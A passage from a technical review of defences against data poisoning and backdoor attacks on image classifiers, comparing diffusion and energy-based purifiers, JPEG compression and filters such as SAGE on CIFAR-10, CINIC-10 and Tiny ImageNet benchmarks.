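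Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, found that standard classifiers were more accurate on images from a single prediction than on images from the full chain. They suggest that the network has all the available information about the image at its first run, and that later steps can only destroy some of it by adding noise. A single prediction also takes far less compute, which matters because they certify a classifier by denoising many noisy copies of each image. Hong and colleagues later used denoising to build a guarantee against poisoning.

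*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), by contrast, reports that more denoising steps could make the defended classifier more robust on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The two results are compatible, because Carlini and colleagues compared accuracy on images with random noise, while the later experiments tested the purifier against an attacker who computed gradients through it. Extra randomness reduces accuracy somewhat but also makes those gradients less reliable.

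When a defender purifies training data, the classifier learns from purified images but then has to recognise raw ones. Blur in the training set could therefore hurt more than it did in Carlini and colleagues' tests, where the classifier had learned from sharp images. AVATAR and the diffusion purifier of Bhat and colleagues both run the full chain of denoising steps.

### Training only on the lower noise levels

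Standard training covers all 1,000 noise levels equally often, but purification with 75 or 125 steps uses only the lowest ones. Only one training example in eight has a noise level that a 125-step purification uses. The usual loss makes this worse by giving less weight to low noise levels. Ho and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, because it lets the network concentrate on harder cases, which improves images generated from scratch.

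Bhat and colleagues therefore trained their model on only the first 250 levels of the same linear schedule. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) had already reported that, with a linear schedule and 64 by 64 pixel images, skipping up to a fifth of the reverse process at the noisy end hardly affected the quality of generated images. Bhat and colleagues cut much more of the schedule, and their model can no longer generate realistic images. It was never trained to start from pure noise, because a training image still has 72% of its strength at level 250.

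They compared five training ranges on Narcissus, with 1% of the training set poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16/255. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Noise levels in training | Poison success, 75 steps | Clean accuracy, 75 steps | Poison success, 125 steps | Clean accuracy, 125 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.0% ± 6.4 | 91.0% | 5.5% ± 4.1 | 89.2% |
| 250 | 7.1% ± 6.9 | 91.0% | 4.4% ± 3.6 | 89.8% |
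| 500 | 8.9% ± 7.3 | 90.5% | 5.5% ± 4.2 | 89.0% |
| 750 | 9.3% ± 6.3 | 90.3% | 6.0% ± 4.6 | 88.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% ± 6.6 | 90.1% | 6.4% ± 5.1 | 88.0% |

With 125 purification steps, the 250-level model has a lower poison success rate than the 1,000-level one (4.4% against 6.4%) and higher accuracy (89.8% against 88.0%). The gain in accuracy is convincing, since the standard deviations are only about 0.2 points. The gain in protection is unconvincing because success rates vary so much among the ten classes that, if the two sets of ten results are independent, the 2-point difference is about as large as its own standard error. The 250-level model did have the lowest average success rate at all four step counts that Bhat and colleagues tried, but those comparisons share the same models and attacks, so they are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

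Bhat and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network using more of its capacity to restore images when it doesn't have to generate them. The shorter range also gives the network more training examples at the levels that matter, which could explain the result equally well. Neither explanation is complete, because both suggest that the 150-level model should have done best, and it didn't. Its poison success was slightly higher than the 250-level model's, though the difference was well within the spread. The two were about equally accurate at 75 steps, but at 125 steps the 150-level model was about 0.6 points less accurate, a gap several times the standard deviations.

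### What the divergence theorem proves

Two theorems are meant to explain why noising and denoising removes poison. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove one of them in *ECLIPSE*, which describes a purifier for training sets in which every image carries a perturbation. Let p_t be the distribution of poisoned images after noising to level t, and q_t the distribution of clean images after the same treatment. Then

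$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t)=-\frac{g(t)^2}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{F}}(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t)\le 0$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell samples of one distribution from samples of the other. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. D_F is the average squared difference between their scores, and g(t)² is the rate at which the process adds noise. Neither can be negative, so adding noise never increases the divergence. Nie and colleagues proved the same result in 2022 for perturbed test images, with the two distributions in the opposite order.

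Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that enough noise will erase any bounded perturbation, but the proof never uses the bound. The theorem would also hold if the attacker had replaced every image of a horse with one of a lorry, because enough noise makes those indistinguishable too. It does not give a noise level that removes the poison while preserving the image.

A small divergence also doesn't guarantee safety. In the standard test case, the attacker alters a tenth of one class, and undefended models learn the poison. Yet 99% of the dataset is unchanged, so if the altered images are a random sample of the class, the divergence in the order Nie and colleagues use is at most about 0.01 before the defender adds any noise.

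Finally, the theorem covers only the step of adding noise. If falling divergence were enough, the defender could train on noisy images without a diffusion model. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject that option for unlearnable examples, arguing that random noise is either ineffective or harmful.

### How much of the pattern the noise hides

With pixels between −1 and 1, a perturbation of 8/255 changes a pixel value by at most 0.063. After 75 steps of adding noise, that maximum has shrunk to 0.061, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.247, about four times as large. In any single pixel, the noise alone therefore seems large enough to hide the perturbation.

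The perturbation covers the whole image, however. If it uses its full allowance in all 3,072 pixel values, its length as a vector is

$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{75}}\times\sqrt{3072}\times 0.063\approx 3.4$$

Projecting the noisy image onto the direction of the pattern means scaling the pattern to length 1, multiplying each pixel value by the scaled pattern's value at that pixel, and adding up the results. The perturbation contributes 3.4 to this sum. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.247, because Gaussian noise of this kind has the same spread in every direction. The perturbation's contribution is therefore more than 13 times the standard deviation of the noise's contribution.

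| Noise level | Image multiplied by | Noise, standard deviation | Pattern's strength in standard deviations | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 13.7 | 93 |
| 125 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 8.2 | 33 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between noisy copies of one image with and without the pattern, which is half the square of the column before it. It falls steadily, as the theorem requires, but at 75 steps it is still so large that someone who knew both the image and the pattern could almost always tell from a noisy copy whether the pattern was there. The pattern falls to one standard deviation of the noise only after about 500 steps, when the image has lost nearly three quarters of its strength.

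A classifier in training is less able to detect the pattern than this ideal observer, because it is given neither the clean image nor the pattern, and ordinary differences between photographs add more noise. But averaging over many images can bring out a repeated backdoor trigger, as it can after Langevin dynamics. It does not bring out Gradient Matching poisons, because each carries its own pattern. In both cases the noise leaves most of the evidence of the poison in the image, so removing the poison depends on the denoiser failing to reproduce it.

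### What the AVATAR theorem adds

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover denoising. Let d be the number of pixel values, δ the perturbation, x the clean image and x̄₀ the purified version of the poisoned one. Let Δ be the expected squared error that the purifier makes on the clean image itself, and μ any positive constant. If the defender chooses t* so that

$$2\log\!\Big(\frac{2\lVert\delta\rVert^2+4d}{\mu\Delta}\Big)\;\le\;t^*\beta_{t^*}\;\le\;\frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

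then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\bar{x}_0-x\rVert^2\le 2(\mu+1)\Delta$$

In the proof, a clean image and a poisoned one both go through the reverse process, and the argument is that each step brings them closer together, apart from the random noise. Since ‖δ‖ appears on the left, a larger perturbation raises the minimum amount of noise. Dolatabadi and colleagues infer that an imperceptible perturbation cannot protect an image against purification.

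The theorem is too weak to support this. It gives a sufficient condition for purification to work, so purification may still work when the condition isn't met. The size of the perturbation also hardly affects the condition. For an 8/255 perturbation on CIFAR-10, the term 2‖δ‖² is at most about 24, while 4d is 12,288, so removing the perturbation would change the sum by at most about 0.2%.

The bound on the error is also too loose to be informative. The left-hand limit can lie below the right-hand one only if μΔ is at least about 2.8d, which makes the error bound more than 5.6d. The squared distance between two images with pixels between −1 and 1 is never more than 4d, so even a purifier that turned every white image black would satisfy the bound.

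The proof has a further difficulty in its assumption that each reverse step pulls any two images together by the factor

$$\lambda_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

which it takes from earlier work by Hyungjin Chung and others. A perfect denoiser has this factor if its training data consists of a single image. In that case the score is −(x_t − √ᾱ_t x₀)/(1 − ᾱ_t), and putting it into the reverse step gives exactly λ_t. Such a model turns every input into the same picture, so of course it erases the poison. A model of real photographs has to keep different images apart, and it pulls them together less strongly wherever it is uncertain which clean image lies behind the noise.

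### What the denoiser keeps

The one-dimensional example used for Langevin dynamics shows where that uncertainty matters. Suppose again that natural images vary along some direction with variance s². The best estimate of the clean value from the noisy one then retains this share of any perturbation in that direction:

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t s^2}{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

At 75 steps, the share retained is 4% if natural images have a standard deviation of 0.05 along the direction, 49% for 0.25 and 94% for 1. Like Langevin dynamics, the denoiser removes patterns that are rare in photographs and keeps common ones. In this simple model, the full reverse chain retains the same share as a single prediction but adds random detail.

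Liu and Wei measured something similar in real diffusion models, using CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. The standard reverse process increased the average distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64, because the purifier's own randomness altered the image far more than the attacker had. This contradicts the common explanation that purification moves a perturbed image back towards the clean one. It also differs from the energy-based purifier, which at first brought poisoned images closer to their originals.

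They then used the same random noise for every input, so that only differences between the inputs could affect the result. Inputs scattered about 1.00 from a clean image ended up 0.24 from their common centre after purification, a roughly fourfold reduction. They attribute the shrinking to directions that lead away from natural images, while perturbations that follow natural variation largely survive.

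The low success rates in the Narcissus sweep suggest that the quarter of the perturbation that remains is usually too weak or too distorted for a classifier to learn. But that quarter is an average, and an attacker may be able to choose a direction in which more survives. Wang and colleagues added noise step by step to eight kinds of perturbation and observed that broad patches of colour dissolved more slowly than fine-grained patterns. The noise is equally strong in every direction, but neighbouring pixels in a patch share the same shift, so averaging over them cancels the noise and leaves the shift. The denoiser also tends to keep such patches, as Langevin dynamics does. Wang and colleagues therefore follow the diffusion step with another that turns some images grey at random and adds a little more noise.

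## Choosing the purification strength, and results on standard attacks

The main setting of either purifier is its number of steps. More steps remove more of the poison but also more of the image's detail. Bhat and colleagues choose the number by measuring how far purification moves clean and poisoned images, because only the attacker knows the target image or the trigger, so the defender cannot test whether the attack still works.

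### Three distances

Take a clean image x, the same image with an attacker's perturbation δ, and the purifier Ψ. Three distances in pixel space, plotted against the number of steps, describe what purification does:

- **‖x − Ψ(x)‖, from the clean image to its purified version.** This is the damage to an image that never carried poison. It starts at zero and grows.
- **‖x − Ψ(x + δ)‖, from the clean image to the purified poisoned image.** It starts at the length of the perturbation. With the EBM, it reaches its minimum at about 150 steps.
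- **‖(x + δ) − Ψ(x + δ)‖, from the poisoned image to its purified version.** This also starts at zero and grows.

After many purification steps, an image ends up about equally far from its clean original whether or not it was poisoned. Much earlier, a purified poisoned image becomes closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. For perturbations of up to 8/255, this happens at about 150 EBM steps or 75 diffusion steps, and Bhat and colleagues use those step counts whenever the victim trains a network from scratch.

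A little geometry shows what the crossing means. Expanding the squared distances gives

$$\lVert\Psi(x+\delta)-x\rVert<\lVert\Psi(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert\iff\langle\Psi(x+\delta)-x,\;\delta\rangle<\tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The inner product on the right measures how much of δ remains in the purified image. The purified image therefore becomes closer to the clean original than to the poisoned image when half of the perturbation is left, measured along the perturbation's own direction. Bhat and colleagues write that these step counts fully purify most of the dataset. That claim is too strong if about half of the pattern remains. The attacks still fail at these settings, as the results below show, which fits the idea that poisons act jointly and that weakening each of them can be enough to stop the attack.

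A defender needs pairs of clean and poisoned images to draw these curves, but the suspect dataset does not provide them. The defender can instead perturb trusted images with a known attack, then purify both the originals and the perturbed copies. The defender must guess the perturbation bound, since larger perturbations need more steps.

Pixel distance is also only a rough measure of what a classifier can learn, so the crossing is best treated as a starting point. Purifying beyond it adds some protection but lowers clean accuracy. Against Narcissus triggers of 16/255, doubling the diffusion steps from 75 to 150 cut average poison success from 7.1% to 4.2% and clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.6%. The defender can measure the loss of accuracy on trusted test images but not the gain in protection, so it would be reasonable to decide first how much accuracy to give up and then use as many steps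 as that allows.

In transfer learning, Bhat and colleagues go far beyond the crossing:

| How the victim trains | EBM steps | Diffusion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network from scratch | 150 | 75 |
| Linear classifier on fixed features | 500 | 125 |
| Whole pre-trained network again | 1,000 | 125 |

The higher settings do not come from the curves, but conditions in the main tests are harsher. The attacker has poisoned 10% of a 500-image dataset, instead of 1% of 50,000 images, and the victim trains without the random crops that weaken poisons in from-scratch training.

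### The benchmark

The benchmark covers the three attacks described earlier, with 100 target images for Gradient Matching, 50 for Bullseye Polytope and ten classes for Narcissus.

Besides CIFAR-10, the tests use CINIC-10 and Tiny ImageNet. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but mixes CIFAR-10 images with others derived from ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. Bhat and colleagues used only poisons that other researchers had published or that were easy to generate, so there are no Gradient Matching results for CINIC-10 and no Narcissus results for Tiny ImageNet.

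The measured success rates are imprecise because there were few targets. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), or 6% if none of 50 succeeds. For Bullseye Polytope on fixed features, the percentages are all multiples of 1/48, so two of the 50 runs are apparently missing.

Bhat and colleagues repeated two of the tests with three random seeds. On Gradient Matching, average attack success was 1.0% with the EBM, 0.7% with JPEG compression and zero with diffusion. On Bullseye Polytope with full retraining, it was zero with the EBM and 0.7% with each of the other two. Differences of about one percentage point between these defences are noise.

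### Three defences to compare with

EPIC tries to remove the poisons during training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduced EPIC, tracked the gradient that each training image produces. In a Gradient Matching attack, the gradients of the effective poisons move away from those of their own class and towards that of the target. They also become very different from one another within a few passes through the data, before the model has learned to misclassify the target. EPIC groups images by their gradients and drops the isolated ones. This should work less well against Narcissus, where all the poisons share one trigger and their gradients are less likely to diverge.

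FrieNDs, the defence introduced in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), keeps every image and adds noise to it. It is based on the premise that poisons create small, sharp regions of high training loss around the images they alter. The defence computes a "friendly" perturbation for each image, as large as possible without changing the network's output, and adds it to the image along with random noise. The friendly perturbation can reach 16/255, twice the attacker's standard bound. Both additions are meant to push images out of the sharp regions.

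JPEG, the common image file format, compresses an image by cutting it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding the finest ones most heavily. A lower quality setting rounds more.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined how JPEG compression affects poisons aimed at a different task, in which an image generator learns a new concept from a handful of pictures. The distribution of perturbation values had two peaks before compression and a single bell-shaped peak after compression at quality 25, as random-looking errors replaced the carefully optimised signal. Like the two purifiers, JPEG removes fine patterns that matter little in photographs, but it identifies them by a fixed rule, while a purifier learns them from data.

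### Results

Each cell below gives poison success, then clean accuracy, both in per cent. For Narcissus, the worst class is in brackets.

| Test | No defence | EPIC | FrieNDs | JPEG | Diffusion | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gradient Matching | 44 / 94.8 | 10 / 85.1 | 0 / 91.2 | 0 / 90.0 | 0 / 90.9 | 1 / 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 44 (94) / 94.9 | 27 (85) / 82.2 | 8 (72) / 91.0 | 1.8 (4) / 92.9 | 1.6 (3) / 91.0 | 1.4 (3) / 92.9 |
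| CINIC-10, Narcissus | 62 (91) / 86.3 | 50 (91) / 81.9 | 11 (82) / 77.5 | 19 (92) / 81.1 | 5 (8) / 79.4 | 8 (29) / 82.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Gradient Matching | 26 / 65.2 | 18 / 60.6 | 2 / 42.7 | 10 / 60.0 | 0 / 50.5 | 2 / 63.3 |
| Transfer, Bullseye Polytope, fixed features | 94 / 83.6 | 67 / 84.3 | 33 / 85.2 | 0 / 92.4 | 0 / 93.8 | 0 / 92.4 |
| Transfer, Bullseye Polytope, full retraining | 46 / 89.8 | 42 / 82.0 | 8 / 87.8 | 0 / 90.4 | 0 / 91.5 | 0 / 87.5 |
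| Transfer, Narcissus, full retraining | 33 (98) / 90.1 | 21 (92) / 88.6 | 3 (17) / 89.8 | 3 (13) / 87.6 | 2 (3) / 90.7 | 2 (4) / 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 transfer, Bullseye Polytope, known model | 98 / 70.1 | 63 / 60.9 | 19 / 60.9 | 8 / 50.4 | 9 / 54.5 | 6 / 65.0 |

(The 72% for FrieNDs comes from the detailed results. The main results table in the paper pairs the 8% average with a worst class of 83%, which belongs to a variant with a different kind of random noise.)

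On CIFAR-10, both purifiers reduce the attacks' success rates to almost zero. A Narcissus success rate of 1.4% is close to the lowest that any defence could reach, because a classifier that gets 7% of images wrong, and spreads its errors evenly over the other classes, would put about 0.8% of all images in any given wrong class even without a trigger. The EBM lowers accuracy by about 2 points and the diffusion model by about 4.

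In one transfer test with fixed features, the diffusion purifier raised accuracy under the Bullseye Polytope attack from 83.6% with no defence to 93.8%. The attack places 50 poisons in a set of 500 images, as many as a whole class if the ten classes are equally large. It therefore damages more than its one target, and removing its effect repairs that damage.

The results come from one group. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) lists the same CIFAR-10 figures beside those of a newer purifier. Most of that team had also worked on the original benchmark, and the figures match to the second decimal place, so they were reprinted rather than measured again.

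### How close JPEG comes

In their slides, Bhat and colleagues call JPEG "a strong baseline", and on CIFAR-10 it is stronger than the main comparison suggests. They tried four quality settings with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch:

| JPEG quality | Gradient Matching, success / accuracy | Narcissus, success (worst class) / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 / 90.0 | 1.7 (3) / 90.2 |
| 50 | 0 / 91.7 | 1.7 (4) / 91.8 |
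| 75 | 2 / 92.7 | 1.8 (4) / 92.9 |
| 85 | 5 / 93.4 | 5.8 (43) / 93.4 |

For Gradient Matching, the main comparison uses JPEG at quality 25. Quality 50 also stopped all 100 attacks and kept 1.7 points more accuracy, putting it slightly ahead of the diffusion purifier. At quality 75, JPEG and the EBM perform almost equally on both attacks. A defender with small images, a ResNet-18 and perturbations of 8/255 would gain little from training a generative model.

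On CINIC-10, however, Narcissus still succeeds 19% of the time on average after JPEG compression. For one class the trigger works 92% of the time, at least as often as without a defence. The highest success rate for any class is 29% with the EBM and 8% with the diffusion model.

JPEG's failure may be partly due to its settings. To save computation, Bhat and colleagues reused the baseline settings that had worked best on CIFAR-10, which for Narcissus means quality 75. Results worsen sharply just above that setting, with the worst class on CIFAR-10 going from 4% to 43% at quality 85. Stronger compression might have done better on CINIC-10, as it did against triggers of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. However, the purifiers also kept their CIFAR-10 step counts, and they held up much better.

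The researchers trained the CINIC-10 purifiers on CIFAR-10, whose images make up part of CINIC-10. Unless they removed the shared images, the purifiers were trained on clean versions of some images they later purified, which may have given them another advantage.

How well JPEG works also depends more on the victim. For a MobileNetV2 trained from scratch under the Narcissus attack, the JPEG settings that kept average poison success below 3% reached at most 87.9% accuracy, against 91.8% with the EBM. In transfer learning with a fully retrained ResNet-18, poison success on the worst Narcissus class was 13% at quality 25 and 86% at quality 75. The latter setting was safe for from-scratch training but gave almost no protection here.

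The length of training also matters. Bhat and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with 80 passes through the data instead of 200. Against Narcissus, FrieNDs looked as good as purification with 80 passes, with an attack success rate of about 3% on the worst class, but the rate was 72% with 200. For JPEG at quality 85 it rose from 5% to 43%, while for both purifiers it stayed at about 3%. A network apparently needs time to learn a faint trigger, so a defence that passes a short test may only have delayed the attack.

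### The EBM or the diffusion model

The two purifiers differ most on datasets with many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, the diffusion model stops all the attacks but lowers accuracy by nearly 15 points, while the EBM lets 2% through and lowers accuracy by about 2 points. The CIFAR-100 transfer test shows the same pattern, with accuracy falling about 16 points with the diffusion model and 5 with the EBM.

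Bhat and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model works. As the number of steps grows, the EBM keeps images closer to their originals because it has learned explicitly which images are probable. The diffusion model has to rebuild them from what is left after noise is added. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, many of which look alike, so the classifier probably depends on details that the diffusion model fills in wrongly. The Tiny ImageNet purifiers were also trained on a different dataset, Caltech-256, and such a mismatch hurts the diffusion model more.

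The choice is harder on CINIC-10. The diffusion model lowers accuracy by 7 points and the EBM by only 4, but with the EBM, more than a quarter of triggered images in one class are still classified as the attacker's target. That figure matters more to a defender worried about backdoors than the similar average attack success rates of 5% and 8%.

Based on these results, the EBM is the better default when perturbations are small, when there are many classes, or when the available generative model was trained on rather different images. The diffusion model is safer when the defender can accept lower accuracy and either expects larger perturbations or cannot tolerate one badly protected class. In CIFAR-10 transfer learning, the diffusion model matched or beat the EBM in both protection and accuracy on every ResNet-18 test.

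Neither the EBM nor the diffusion model is always the best defence. When the victim fully retrained a MobileNetV2 on data with Narcissus poisons, the attack's success rate in the worst class was 19% with the EBM and 17% with the diffusion model, but 6% with FrieNDs. Accuracy was lower with FrieNDs, at 83.1%, compared with 84.2% for the EBM and 86.9% for the diffusion model. The MobileNetV2 result is an exception to Bhat and colleagues' claim that their methods are the state of the art for all the additional networks they tried.

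### Removing suspect images instead

A filter tries to find and discard the poisoned images instead of altering every image. EPIC, the only filter in the comparison above, did badly, but a newer filter, SAGE (Han et al., 2026), does far better against targeted attacks.

SAGE needs a small set of images whose status an expert has verified. By default there are 22 of them, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. So few examples could not train a classifier without overfitting, so SAGE fits nothing to them. It first trains a network φ on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to turn each image into 256 features. During this training, the network has to predict the labels of some images by a vote among others, in which similar images count for more. That teaches it to place images with the same label close together. The network then stays fixed, and the same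 kind of vote decides whether a suspect image x is poisoned:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(\phi(x),\phi(x_j))\big)\,g_j}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(\phi(x),\phi(x_j))\big)}$$

The sums run over the verified images x_j, where g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature lists, and τ, which the network learns in training, sets how much more weight the nearest images get in the vote. SAGE discards x if the result is at least 0.5.

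The clean examples have to cover all the classes. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of evenly across classes, the number of clean images that SAGE wrongly removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. If a class has no clean example, its clean images probably have no good match among the clean examples, so the verified poisons can win the vote.

Han and colleagues tested three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10: Gradient Matching, Bullseye Polytope and the older Feature Collision. They used perturbation bounds of 8/255, 16/255 and 22/255, with 20 poisoned datasets per setting. In every setting, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons and discarded 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the discarded images were clean. No Feature Collision or Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded afterwards, and at most one in 20 Gradient Matching attacks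 did, compared with 75% to 100% without a defence. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but this still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The same experiments cast doubt on the explanation for why EPIC works. Against Gradient Matching at 8/255, EPIC discarded about 19,400 images, 39% of the dataset, but only 58 of the 500 poisons. Discarding the same number of images at random would have removed about 194 poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 75% to 10%. The 58 may have been the poisons that made the attack work, as EPIC's design assumes, or training on a smaller, changing set of images may disrupt the attack by itself.

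SAGE is much weaker against backdoors. Han and colleagues tested Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, an attack that uses a standard trigger and carefully selects which images of the target class should carry it:

| Backdoor attack | Success, no defence | Success with SAGE | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
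| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The paper presents this as the best available balance between protection and accuracy, but the backdoor still works on 13% to 46% of triggered images. Against Narcissus, three of the rival filters left lower attack success rates, between 4% and 12%, at accuracies of 90% to 91%.

Filters have an inherent difficulty with backdoors because the poisons they miss keep their full strength. A filter that catches 95% of 500 poisons leaves 25, which was enough for the original, stronger version of Narcissus to succeed. A purifier weakens the trigger in every poison without having to identify which examples are poisoned.

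No published experiment tests SAGE and a purifier on the same poisons. Han and colleagues compare SAGE only with other filters. Narcissus's 13% success rate against SAGE is not directly comparable with its 1.4% against the EBM, because Bhat and colleagues used a weaker version of the attack. Without a defence, Narcissus succeeded 44% of the time in their tests and 91% in the SAGE experiments. Gradient Matching was also stronger in the SAGE experiments, succeeding 75% of the time, compared with 44% in Bhat and colleagues' tests at the same perturbation bound.

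Accuracy is also hard to compare. After a Gradient Matching attack, models trained on data filtered by SAGE reached about 90% accuracy, some 5 points below the undefended models. The removed images are unlikely to be the cause, because another filter, Deep k-NN, removed only about 205 images at the 8/255 bound and its models also ended at 90%. Some other difference in training probably accounts for most of the gap.

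Unlike a purifier, SAGE also needs at least two confirmed poisons from the current attack, which are hard to spot by eye. Han and colleagues suggest that forensic work after an incident could supply them. That would suit a defender who already knows of an attack better than one cleaning scraped data as a precaution. They also assume that none of the 20 clean examples is a poison, and did not test what happens if one is.

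## Choosing the purifier's training data: shifted, scarce or poisoned

A purifier has to learn what natural images look like before it can clean any. The obvious source is the dataset that needs cleaning, which the defender already suspects is poisoned. Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, pointed out that earlier work on diffusion purifiers had avoided this problem by assuming access to the clean originals. Dolatabadi and colleagues, for example, ran their main CIFAR-10 tests with a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10, although a defender who had those images would not need to purify anything.

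A defender can train the purifier on different public images, collect a small number of trusted ones, train on the suspect data anyway, or download a model that someone else has trained.

### Training on other images

Bhat and colleagues tested how far the purifier's training images can differ from the images it has to clean. They trained EBMs and diffusion models on datasets increasingly unlike CIFAR-10, then used each model to purify CIFAR-10 training sets poisoned with Narcissus. The most distant datasets were Flowers-102 and Labeled Faces in the Wild. The closest was CIFAR-10 itself, which they call a "cheating" baseline because the purifier has already seen clean versions of the poisoned images.

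They measured the distance between datasets with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one runs both sets of images through Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the features it produces for each image. If the features of the two sets have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

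The distance is zero when the means and covariances are the same. Researchers mostly use it to judge how closely generated images resemble real ones. Inception was trained to recognise objects, so the FID probably depends more on what the images show than on sharpness or fine texture, which may matter more for purification.

Both purifiers kept poison success low regardless of their training data. Clean accuracy fell only slightly with the EBM, even when it was trained on flowers or faces, but fell markedly with the diffusion model as its training data became less similar to the images it purified. Part of that loss may come from having less training data, since Flowers-102 has only about 8,000 images and the face dataset about 13,000, compared with 70,000 in the ImageNet set that Bhat and colleagues normally used.

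A small shift in the training data does almost no harm to an EBM. Pooladzandi and colleagues trained one EBM on CIFAR-10, without the images that an attack might use, and another only on ImageNet pictures. With a classifier trained from scratch, both gave a clean accuracy of 92.9% and a Narcissus success rate of 1.3% to 1.4%. In transfer learning with full retraining, where purification takes 1,000 steps instead of 150, the ImageNet version gave 89.8% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 version 91.4%. A mismatch probably does more harm when purification runs longer, because the model has more steps in which to replace unfamiliar detail.

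Protection survives the shift probably because the added noise disturbs the trigger whatever the model has learned, and training on flowers would not lead the model to restore it. Accuracy suffers because a denoiser removes most of the variation in directions where its own training images hardly vary. Faces presumably vary little in many directions in which ships and frogs differ widely, so a model trained on faces removes most of those differences along with the poison.

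Langevin dynamics has the same tendency, so something else must explain why the EBM loses less accuracy. The diffusion model probably loses more because it has to rebuild what the noise has covered, using only what it learned from flowers or faces. The Langevin chain starts from the intact image and changes it a little at a time, so detail the EBM hasn't learned is more likely to survive.

### Similar classes or more images

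Dolatabadi and colleagues ran a comparable test on unlearnable examples, images that their owners have perturbed so that nobody else can train a useful classifier on them. Every training image carries a perturbation, so purification succeeds if a classifier trained on the result is accurate. They took a ready-made diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10, trained three more on other data, and used each to purify CIFAR-10 after each of seven attacks. One of the attacks, TAP, perturbs each image so that an already trained classifier misclassifies it. The table gives the final classifier's accuracy in per cent.

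| Purifier's training data | Average over seven attacks | TAP alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 perturbed by TAP | 61.7 | 35.1 |
| No purifier, JPEG compression | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| No defence | 14.8 | 7.9 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the gap closes as the purifier's training data gets closer to the true data. But the CIFAR-100 purifier did better than the ImageNet one against all seven attacks, even though they had chosen the ten ImageNet classes to match those of CIFAR-10, with airliners for aeroplanes and zebras for horses, and CIFAR-100 covers different classes. The CIFAR-100 purifier was also a better generative model, with an FID of 4.9 compared with 17.3. Ten ImageNet classes contain at most about 13,000 images and CIFAR-100 contains 50,000, so the number of images may have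 mattered more than the choice of classes. The ImageNet purifier was hardly worth training, since JPEG compression gave higher accuracy against five of the seven attacks.

Results from a purifier trained on many more images support this reading. Dolatabadi and colleagues downloaded a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet, more than a million images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. On CIFAR-10, it gave accuracies only 0.2 to 2.7 points below those of the purifier trained on clean CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, it beat the purifiers trained on those datasets against five of six attacks. Some of that advantage may come from settings that alter the images less. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ImageNet model's output stayed somewhat closer to the originals than the usual purifier's did.

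The purifier also does not seem to rely on memorizing particular images. When Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the diffusion model on one part of a dataset and applied the attacks to another, the final classifier did as well as when the two parts overlapped.

They also perturbed the photographs of 50 people in WebFace, a face-recognition dataset, by up to 16/255, and purified them with a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Recognition of the 50 people recovered after three of the four attacks. The fourth attack uses large patches, which remained visible after purification. The purifier worked at a different image size, so they had to enlarge the photographs and then shrink them again, which may have contributed to the failure.

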